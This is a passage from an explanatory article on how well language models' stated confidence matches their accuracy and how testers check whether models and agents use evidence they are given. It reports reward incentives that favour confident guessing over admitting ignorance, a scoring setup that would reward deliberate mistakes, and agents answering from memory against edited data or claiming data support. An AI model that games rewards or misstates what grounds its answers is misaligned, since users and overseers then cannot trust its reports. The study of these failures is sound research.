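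Model C is an easy case because it uses only two confidence levels. For a model with many, the curve may have the wrong shape. Silva Filho and colleagues show that the curve fits underconfident classifiers well but overconfident ones poorly, and that applying it to a classifier that is already calibrated makes the calibration worse. Beta calibration, an alternative with three parameters, can correct both underconfidence and overconfidence, and can leave confidence levels unchanged when they are already calibrated.

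Since these functions normally keep the reports in the same order, they improve neither the resolution nor the AUROC.

### Why reinforcement learning can produce overconfidence

A language model first learns to predict text. If a question in the training data is followed by answer X 60% of the time and answer Y 40% of the time, the model gets its best expected score by giving them those probabilities. Xie and colleagues explain that this kind of training, which includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, favours calibrated token probabilities.

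In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and that answer X is right 60% of the time and answer Y 40%. A model that picks X in 60% of its attempts and Y in 40% gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. One that always picks X gets 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of X towards 100%, although X is still right only 60% of the time. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same tendency of models to put most of their probability on a single output. This tendency makes token probabilities too high and makes repeated samples agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

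A model's stated confidence can be miscalibrated when it is trained with a binary reward, which depends only on whether the answer is correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) notes that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and that admitting ignorance gets the same reward as a mistake. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

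Another cause of overconfidence is training on human preferences, where the reward comes from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) traced overconfidence to these reward models. Bani-Harouni and colleagues summarise the finding as reward models favouring answers that state high confidence.

The experiments support part of this account. Xie and colleagues found average ECEs between 0.11 and 0.26 in five open models. Further supervised fine-tuning of one of them, Qwen3-4B, cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88, whereas reinforcement learning on the same data made its confidence less reliable. But *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, left confidence about where it had started, with most values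 near 100%, so the fault in that study existed before this round of training.

Reinforcement learning can reduce the ECE while leaving a model's confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues raised a model's accuracy from 40% to 63% and lowered its ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 by rewarding it for correct answers. But its Brier score was also 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores a model with 63% accuracy would get by claiming 100% confidence every time.

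### Training with a proper scoring rule

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated confidence q counts:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p. It then equals p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer with an accurate confidence.

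The first term is needed because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the log score would bring the problem back, even with the first term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given at 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate mistake at 0% confidence would earn 0.

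The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the chance of answering correctly depended on what was in the input. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six datasets it had not trained on.

| Training | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE on six other datasets |
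|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same under both rewards (63% and 62%). In a separate run on mathematics problems, ECE was 0.10 with the new reward and 0.26 with the ordinary one. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

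The ECE of 0.03 makes the result look better than it is. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, while stating 62% confidence for every answer would have scored 0.24 with an ECE of 0. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69. The average gap of 21 points on the six other datasets is still large.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the log score without rewarding deliberate mistakes. Their model writes an answer and then states its confidence from 0 to 10, and the training adjusts only the stated confidence. On trivia questions, the ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, with no change in accuracy.

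Without further training, the same model's ECE on medical exam questions was 0.11, down from 0.45. On common-sense questions the ECE stayed at about 0.29, but the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, an effect of the training that the ECE alone would not have shown.

Both teams used models of at most 9 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest models. In later work, *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence that a model states about its reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends it by adding a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model learns to state low confidence on its own wrong answers without learning to imitate those answers.

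### Overconfidence on hard questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from the US law school admission test, and most were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect.

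To vary only the difficulty, the team asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true chance. For the one-year range, the models stated 34% on average when the true chance was 10%. For the 20-year range, they stated 81% when the true chance was 92%.

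Here miscalibration comes partly from insensitivity to the input, because the models' confidence fell too little as questions got harder. In Claude Haiku 3, a chat model from 2024, overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty, as it would if the model's confidence did not depend on difficulty. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the six chat models.

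### Results for models of 2026

ConfidenceBench has 200 unpublished four-option questions, including some that only someone who was there could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran it on 15 models. Choosing at random and stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

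Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103. The Gemini model was right 82.7% of the time, and stating 82.7% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.143, so its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though only 70.5% of their answers were right.

Two models can state the same confidence but differ widely in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a chart-reading quiz with only 34 underlying questions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time but stated only 89% confidence.

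The largest recent calibration failure comes from mathematics research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62% on the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, but it settled nine (10%), with computer-checked proofs. The ECE was 0.51 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% each time.

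Its estimates still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. It settled three of the eight problems it rated at 80–89%, but only two of the 42 it rated at 50–59%. Replacing each estimate with the success rate for its range would cut the Brier score on these problems to 0.083. A mathematician could therefore use the estimates to decide which problems to try first, while ignoring the percentages themselves.

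Some of the overconfidence comes from how the model chose the problems. Anyone who makes rough estimates and keeps only the high ones will keep many that are too high, even if the estimates are right on average. Predicting success before starting work is also a different task from judging a finished answer.

In other tests, stated confidence has not even helped with ranking. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to a question about happiness and asked them to match each to its author: a 17-year-old, a 28-year-old or a 45-year-old. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. The correlation in the table is between confidence and correctness within each model, across four versions of the task. The other two columns cover only the version without background information.

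| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

For five of the six models, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be right, and for three of those five they were more likely to be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol is much like the model that states 71% every time. Its average confidence almost equals its accuracy, but its confidence in a particular answer doesn't indicate whether that answer is right.

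Lee presents this as a case study, and it cannot show how common the problem is. The three texts were deliberately chosen to run against stereotype, and every model received the same three repeatedly, so the correlations mostly reflect how confidence varied between attempts at the same puzzle. They do not show whether a model is less confident on hard questions than on easy ones, a comparison in which Michael and colleagues found a strong signal in reasoning models.

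The source of an answer may affect calibration as much as its difficulty. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* compares models that reach similar accuracy in different ways and finds that models relying on partial or outdated memory are much more overconfident than models that have no relevant knowledge or that reason from evidence in the input.

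## How can you test whether a model uses its input?

To find out whether a model used a particular piece of evidence, a tester has to change the input and run the model again, because a record of the model's reports and the outcomes cannot show this. The weakest methods remove the evidence and measure accuracy, while the strongest edit the evidence so that the correct answer changes in a known way.

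### Removing the input

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A model that never sees the premise should do no better than guess. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets. On six of them, it beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. On SNLI, the largest dataset, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline.

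The workers who built SNLI read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they fell into habits. For example, they often used words such as "no", "sleeping" and "cat" in contradictions. A model that learns these habits can often guess the label without the premise.

Researchers use the same control for other kinds of evidence, such as images and data files. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark without the X-rays. On new questions from the benchmark, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

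A model that can answer correctly without the evidence doesn't need it, but may still use it when it is available. Suppose Model B from the medical example must answer "ill" or "well". With the test results, it answers "ill" for the 260 patients who test positive and is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients. Without them, it answers "well" for everyone and is right about 800. It keeps 89% of its accuracy without the test, even though the test changes its answer for every patient with a positive result. Asadi and colleagues calculate the same ratio for images, and the 70–80% they report for four leading models does not by itself show that those models ignore the images they are given.

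Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models use the premise when it is present. They mostly chose examples whose label a model could guess from the hypothesis, then rewrote the premise so that the label changed. One hypothesis describes a little girl riding her ox in a desert. It contradicts the original premise, in which she is walking an ox in a green field, but follows from the new one, in which she is sitting on an ox in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would repeat the old label and be wrong.

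After training on full sentence pairs, RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, got 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right and about as many of another 300 from a related dataset. So the model did use the premise, but the paper's title is a little too strong, because the model was right only 42% of the time when the edit changed the correct label from "neither" to "implies".

A hypothesis-only model's poor performance also doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, chosen so that the pair revealed the label but neither word did so alone. A model that sees both sentences can use the code words to label every example correctly without understanding either sentence, but the code words don't help a model that sees only one. In a more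 extreme version, the dataset contains only the code words, and a model that sees one of the two can do no better than chance.

They found a milder version in real data. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised a hypothesis-only model's accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%. For instance, the word "camera" helped the model label "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, because children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras.

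### Removing the input from the same model

A hypothesis-only baseline is a separate model, so it reveals patterns in the data but not what the full model does. One alternative is to delete the premise and rerun the full model, but Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that the result is hard to interpret. The model may change its answer because it relied on the premise, or because it was never trained on inputs with half missing.

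One test replaces the premise with one from another example. "The other men shuffled" becomes "The dog barked", while the hypothesis is still "The other men were shuffled around". The two sentences are now unrelated, so the right label is "neither". The test takes cases where the model first gave a label other than "neither" and counts how often the label changes after the swap. This works only if the swap changes the right answer, so the researchers checked 50 swaps by hand in each of ten datasets. The model's old label had become wrong in 92% to 100% of them.

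Accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. As the team put more solved examples into the prompt of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the model's accuracy rose but its answers depended less on the part of the input they swapped.

With current models, the result also depends on how the tester words the prompt. Asadi and colleagues removed the images and tried two prompts. When they asked the usual question without mentioning that the image was missing, models often described an image that was not there. When they told the model that it had no image and should guess, its accuracy dropped markedly. A no-image score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the prompt.

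*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without the image, because a single response does not show whether the model used the image. The comparison, which the paper treats as a proxy, still leaves some doubt. If both answers are "pneumonia", the model may have ignored the X-ray, or it may have used the X-ray and reached the same diagnosis.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model ignores the image only if its distribution of answers is the same whatever the image. The paper explains that training can produce such a model when the question alone nearly determines the answer throughout the training data. A model that ignores images then has almost the lowest possible error, and more data of the same kind will not reveal the problem. Access to the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points across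 the paper's ten subject areas. Where the gain is one point, accuracy can hardly distinguish a model that uses the image from one that ignores it.

### Gradients and Sobol indices

Sensitivity analysis measures how much an output changes as each input varies. The method that needs the least computation is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input. A single backward pass through a neural network gives the slopes for all the inputs. But a slope describes only the effect of very small changes, and it can be close to zero for an input that matters a lot.

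Suppose a model calculates the log odds of illness as −5 + 10t, where t is 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one, and converts the result to a probability p. It reports 99.3% after a positive test and 0.7% after a negative one, so its answer depends entirely on the test. The slope of the probability is 10 × p(1 − p). At a positive test this is

10 × 0.9933 × 0.0067 = 0.067

Judging by the slope alone, changing the test to negative would lower the probability by about 7 points, but it would actually fall by 99. The output is saturated, meaning that it is so close to its limit that the curve is nearly flat. A model that relied on the test twice as heavily, with log odds of −10 + 20t, would have a slope of only 0.0009. A tiny gradient can therefore mean either that the model ignores the test or that the test has pushed the output close to its limit.

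Measuring the slope of the log odds solves the problem in this example because that slope is 10 everywhere. But large networks can also have flat regions in their inner layers, which this method doesn't fix. A technique called integrated gradients averages the slopes along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and the average accounts for the whole change in the output. However, the path includes inputs that never occur in practice, such as a half-positive test.

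Sobol indices, which take their name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, cover the whole range of inputs. They divide the variance of the output Y among the inputs. The first-order index of an input Xᵢ is the share of the variance that knowledge of Xᵢ alone would remove on average:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The total index is the share that remains on average when every input except Xᵢ is known:

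Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Take Y = 3X₁ + X₂, where the inputs are independent and both have variance v. Multiplying an input by 3 multiplies its variance by 9, so the variance of Y is 9v + v = 10v. The first-order index of X₁ is 9v/10v = 0.9 and that of X₂ is 0.1. The total indices are also 0.9 and 0.1, because neither input's effect depends on the other's value.

The two indices differ when inputs interact. If Y = X₁X₂ and each input is equally likely to be 1 or −1, knowing one input does not help predict Y, so both first-order indices are 0. Both total indices are 1. The code words that Feng and colleagues planted work the same way, since neither is informative without the other. The total index is therefore the one to use for detecting input insensitivity. If the inputs are independent and one has a total index of 0, the output does not depend on that input anywhere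 in the range tested, except in cases with probability zero.

All these figures depend on the distribution of inputs the tester chooses. If X₁ varies only a tenth as widely as before, its variance falls to v/100 and its index drops from 0.9 to 0.08, although the model has not changed.

Sensitivity indices can also mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model's output is simply X₁, and both inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. The first-order index of X₂ is then 0.9² = 0.81, even though the model never uses X₂, and the total index of X₁ is only 0.19. Similarly, a hospital could overestimate how much a model relies on a referral letter if the letter usually agrees with the test result. Sampling the inputs independently avoids this problem, but it creates combinations of letters and test results that would rarely occur in real patients.

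The indices also don't show the direction of an effect, so Y = −3X₁ + X₂ has the same indices as Y = 3X₁ + X₂. If the test result is the only input that varies, Model B, Model C and a model that responds to the test result in the wrong direction all have a total index of 1. The tester needs to know the correct response to find out whether a model responds correctly.

### Tests in which the answer should stay the same

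CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) tests language models with edits whose effect the tester can predict. In an invariance test, the edit is irrelevant, so the prediction should not change. For example, a complaint about an airline is still a complaint if someone changes the destination. In a directional test, the edit should push the prediction one way, as when someone adds an insult to the complaint. For contrast sets (Gardner et al., 2020), experts make small edits to test questions, usually changing the right answer. The tester then knows the new right answer as well as the direction of the change.

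Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put the idea behind invariance tests into a formula. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of a film when a model predicts a reviewer's star rating. Let X(z) be the review as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

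f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

with an exception for cases of probability zero. Checking this directly requires two versions of the same review, and ordinary data contain only one. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out which patterns an invariant model must show in ordinary data, and found that they depend on what causes what.

Because a reviewer's opinion of a film causes the text of the review, an invariant model must give the same distribution of predictions for every genre among reviews with the same true rating. Its average prediction across all ratings may still differ between genres, since one genre may get better ratings.

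The causal direction is reversed when a model predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, because the text causes the votes. Suppose the review's tone should not affect the prediction, and tone and votes are otherwise linked only by a common cause, such as the type of product. An invariant model must then give the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews overall.

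Training a model to satisfy the wrong condition can make it more sensitive to irrelevant edits, as happened in one experiment with shopping reviews. Medical data usually resemble the film reviews, since illness causes symptoms and test results. A hospital that wants its model to ignore patients' addresses should therefore compare the model's predictions across districts separately for ill and healthy patients.

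A model that satisfies the right statistical condition may still not meet the definition of invariance. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved that no set of such conditions limits how often an edit would change a prediction. For example, a model could answer "ill" for half of the men and half of the women, but reverse its answer whenever someone changes the sex on a chart. Editing the charts would immediately reveal that the model isn't invariant for any patient, even though its statistics are identical for both sexes.

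The larger weakness of invariance tests is that a constant model passes all of them. Models A and D give every patient the same probability, so no edit can change their answers. Fawkes and Evans show that constant models can be the only ones that pass. In almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that Z does not influence. If Z influences every variable, only constant functions are invariant. Veitch and colleagues saw a model become constant in practice when too strong a penalty during training made it give every input the same label.

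Each invariance test should therefore be paired with a test in which the answer should change. For the patients, a tester could reword the test result in one test and reverse it in the other. Models A and D fail the reversal, while B and C pass both tests. C passes because its answer does change, though by the wrong amount.

Accuracy can also reveal a dependence that an invariance test misses. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examines models used as judges to find the error in a record of another AI's work. It moves one misleading cue in the record and leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. It also measures accuracy, because a judge may depend on a cue without following it to its new position.

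### Stability and responsiveness side by side

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, reports both kinds of test for the same models. The study adds up the probabilities that a language model assigns to phrases with the same meaning. If "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, the "urgent" state gets 0.60. A correction fitted on separate cases then turns these totals into estimates of how likely each state is. Dixon simulated the cases in the main experiment, so the correct probabilities were known exactly.

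Adding up the probabilities of phrases also worked better than asking the same model to write out a probability. On 200 short market commentaries, the first method gave the right description of the market 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the second.

Dixon then edited the prompts for two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and its 2024 predecessor. The table shows how often the estimate stayed within a preset margin after edits that should not matter, and how often it moved in the right direction in response to contradictory evidence.

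| Edit | Should the estimate change? | GPT-4.1 mini | 2024 predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | No | 94% stable | 100% stable |
| Evidence moved ahead of the definitions | No | 71% stable | 81% stable |
| One piece of evidence contradicted | Yes | 96% correct direction | 100% correct direction |

The size of the changes also helps show whether a model uses its input. An irrelevant administrative sentence shifted 5% of the phrase probability in one model and 7% in the other, while contradictory evidence shifted 17% and 26%. A model that hardly uses its input would also show small shifts (as Dixon puts it, "constancy alone is uninformative"), and one that reacts to any edit would also show large shifts. Together, the results suggest that both models used the evidence, although their estimates also depended on where it appeared in the prompt.

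The study is small, with 24 scenarios for the rewording tests and 12 for the contradictions, each run twice. The results also describe the models together with Dixon's correction, so the confidence the models state in words could behave differently.

### Preserving, withdrawing and reversing the evidence

The most demanding tests check whether a particular correct answer came from the evidence. Zhang and Li (2026) studied AI agents that write and run code to analyse biological data. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, they argue that no score computed from a single run can show where an answer came from.

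Any run, including its data, analysis steps and answer, could come from either of two agents that would respond differently to other data. If the data had pointed to a different answer, one agent would have given that answer and the other would have repeated its original one. A score based only on the run, such as a grade for the written analysis, must be the same for both agents, so it cannot distinguish between them.

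This argument is about proof, but a single run can still make one explanation far more likely than another. If a file contains a random twelve-digit code and the agent reports the code, it almost certainly read the file. The argument matters most when the agent could easily get the answer another way, such as by remembering a published result or ruling out the other options in a multiple-choice question.

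To solve this, Zhang and Li run the same agent on several versions of the data. In one question, the agent must pick which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a sample of human tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. For each gene, they calculate its average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and the gene with the highest result is the answer that the data support.

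| Version | Edit | Answer the data support |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence preserved | Shuffle the cells and genes and rename the samples | PECAM1 |
| Evidence withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 from the data | None |
| Evidence reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 | PAX7 |

After a withdrawal, the agent should change its answer or report that the data are insufficient to answer the question. After a reversal, it should give the new answer. An agent that answers correctly on the original data can respond to the two edits in several ways.

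| After withdrawal | After reversal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its answer or reports the gap | Gives the new answer | It analysed the data |
| Keeps its answer | Gives the new answer | It ruled out the other options |
| Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer | It answered from memory |
| Changes its answer or reports the gap | Keeps its answer | It responds to missing evidence but not to contrary evidence |

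Zhang and Li's measure of evidence-grounded accuracy counts only correct answers that fit the first row. The explanations are inferences from behaviour, since the test does not measure what happens inside the model. The table shows why a tester needs both edits. With PECAM1 deleted, an agent can check the other three genes, find that none fits and choose PECAM1 by elimination. A tester who only withdrew the data would think this agent had ignored them, and one who only reversed the data would think it relied on them fully.

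An agent may have good reason to resist a reversal in the data. A biologist who knows that PECAM1 marks these cells might reasonably conclude that someone had mislabelled the file. To separate prior knowledge from poor analysis, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in both the data and the questions. The evidence stays the same, but the agent can no longer recall which gene to expect. If it follows the reversed data only when the names are hidden, it is able to analyse the data, and its prior knowledge probably outweighed what it found when the names were visible.

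### Designing a test

1. Decide on the correct response to each edit before running the model. Zhang and Li chose their statistic in advance and recalculated it on every edited file. Only 22 of the 193 questions in their main benchmark had an answer that such a statistic could determine, and they dropped four of those because the original data did not support the official answer. Edited text needs a human check. In Srikanth and Rudinger's study, one author made each edit and the other labelled the result without seeing the intended answer.

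2. Run the model several times on the unedited input. If its answer changes in 10% of reruns, an edit that changes 15 answers out of 100 is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce at least 15 changes about 7% of the time. Repeated runs cannot replace a larger set of questions. Dixon took 2,600 measurements from each model but treated them as 520 cases, because each case had been run five times.

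3. Look for leaks that give away the original answer. One agent in Zhang and Li's early trials detected a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file. Some of their data files also contained summaries calculated before the edit. They solved both problems by using one program to write every version, including the original, and by removing the summaries. Asadi and colleagues found that merely naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy without images.

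4. Check that the model is not just reacting to an unnatural input. A blank image or a missing sentence may confuse a model that would have handled a realistic change correctly. Include an edit that disturbs the input about as much but preserves the evidence. When Zhang and Li shuffled and renamed their data, answers changed no more often than between ordinary reruns, so disruption alone is unlikely to explain the changes that followed their other edits.

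These steps take time. Zhang and Li built and checked each edit by hand, and their study covers only 22 questions across two benchmarks. Removing the input takes much less work and can show which questions most need editing. If accuracy falls to chance without the evidence, and its absence did not itself confuse the model, then the model was using the evidence at least some of the time. Hand-made edits are most valuable for questions that the model can answer without the evidence.

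## How often do current AI systems ignore evidence they are given?

When Zhang and Li edited biological data to support a different answer, AI agents built on Claude models still gave their original answer in 30% of runs. This is the most direct measurement so far because Zhang and Li knew the correct response to every edit. But their experiment covers few questions, and studies using other methods have found both higher and lower rates.

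The main part of the experiment has 18 multiple-choice questions from 13 published studies of gene activity in single cells. They ask, for example, which cell type is most common in a tissue, or which gene marks a given cell type. The agents had no internet access. Biomni, a biomedical research agent, ran once on each version of the data, and the other agents ran three times.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Follows reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
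|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

Giving the three Claude models in the first rows the data raised their average accuracy by only 12 percentage points, from 83% to 95%. Their evidence-grounded accuracy, which also requires the right response both when evidence is missing and when it is reversed, was 41%.

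Some of the other 59% of runs still used the data. About one in five correct runs followed the reversal but not the withdrawal, which is the pattern expected from elimination. A similar share followed neither, which is the pattern expected from memory.

A stricter version of the measure requires the agent, when the evidence is missing, to say explicitly that the data cannot settle the question. All six agents score between 17% and 28% on this version. Haiku loses much of its lead because it often changed its answer without saying that anything was missing. With only 18 questions, each model's rate of following reversed data has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so the differences between models are uncertain.

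### Agents that report a gap and answer anyway

On the question about endothelial cells in tendon, all 16 runs chose PECAM1 both with the original data and after Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the file. Only the three Haiku runs reported that the data were not enough to answer the question. Opus reported that the gene was missing but still picked PECAM1 as "the only option left". When the reversed data supported PAX7, five of the 16 runs switched to it.

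Across all 18 questions, in 35% of the runs with missing evidence, the Claude agents said the data were insufficient to answer the question. In 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway, but the format required them to pick an option and offered none for insufficient data.

To test this explanation, Zhang and Li added an option to abstain. The Claude agents never chose it on intact data, but chose it in 57% of runs with missing evidence. Their benchmark credit for the original answer in those runs fell from 77% to 31%. In one case, Sonnet had found that a gene was missing and answered with what it called a "low-confidence extrapolation", but it abstained once the option was added.

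The forced choice therefore explains more than half of the unsupported answers after a deletion. It explains much less after a reversal, where the data support one of the original options and the extra option reduced credit for the old answer only from 30% to 21%.

### Competition from prior knowledge

An agent that has memorized the answer may rely on its memory more than on the file. Zhang and Li tested this by replacing the gene names with codes in ten of the questions.

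| Claude agents on ten gene questions | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Follows reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Credit for the original answer after a deletion | 79% | 52% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

When the real names were visible, the agents often gave the familiar answer instead of the one the reversed data supported. They were able to analyse the data, since they followed them in 93% of runs once the names were hidden. The two GPT-5.6 models showed the same change. Agents can still work by elimination when the names are hidden, which is why half of the credit after a deletion remained.

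Another comparison gives less support to this explanation. Agents followed 62% of reversals when their answer without data had been correct, and 57% when it had been wrong. If knowing the answer made agents resist the data, the first figure should be lower than the second. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with hidden names, because the questions also differ in other ways and only three of the 18 were hard to answer without data.

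### When is it reasonable to distrust the data?

Some resistance to reversed data is reasonable, because files can contain labelling errors. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the marker is PECAM1 rather than PAX7. If PECAM1 were the marker, labelling errors would produce the reversed pattern in 1% of files. If PAX7 were the marker, almost every file would show that pattern. Seeing the reversed pattern therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1/100, which lowers the odds to about 10 to 1. The agent should still answer PECAM1, but its confidence should drop from 99.9% to about 91%.

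The wording of some questions strengthens this defence. For example, the tendon question asks which marker "was used to identify endothelial cells". Taken literally, this asks what the biologists did, and editing their file doesn't change that.

Some agents did give this kind of reason. RHO is a gene that is active in rods, one of the two main types of light-sensing cell in the eye. After Zhang and Li moved its activity to the other type, cones, Sonnet decided that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from known biology. But most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed reversals that should arouse no suspicion, such as a change in the proportions of different cell types, only slightly more often than reversals overall (67% compared with 61%).

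Zhang and Li object that agents applied this distrust only to evidence that contradicted the answer they expected. The agents' reports were more informative than their answers. Agents claimed full support from the data in only 13% of runs where they kept the original answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of runs where they followed the reversal. An agent that keeps a well-founded answer and reports that the file contradicts it has not ignored the evidence, although its answer counts as a failure under evidence-grounded accuracy.

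### Problems with no familiar answer

Poor analysis is another possible explanation, and it is easiest to test on problems where agents have no answer to remember. Zhang and Li also used four genetics problems with computer-generated data. Opus solved 42% of them, Sonnet 17% and Haiku none. But low accuracy did not mean that the agents ignored the data. In one problem, swapping the patients and the healthy controls should change an effect of 2.40 to −2.40. Opus's estimate correctly changed sign, from 1.87 to −1.87, but it received no credit for either answer because both were too far from the true values.

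Across the four problems, the Claude agents' answers changed as the edit required 53% of the time. Two runs on identical data agreed only 47% of the time, so imprecise analysis could explain most of the failures. But the agents did miss some deletions. When the researchers shuffled the genetic data among donors, which destroys any real link with gene activity, the agents reported an effect near zero but never said that the signal was gone.

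*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) looked for ignored evidence in agents' written reasoning. The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in a sample of the run records as, for example, a hypothesis, a test or evidence, and marked the links between steps. Its labels matched human experts' labels 96% of the time in a check on 25 records.

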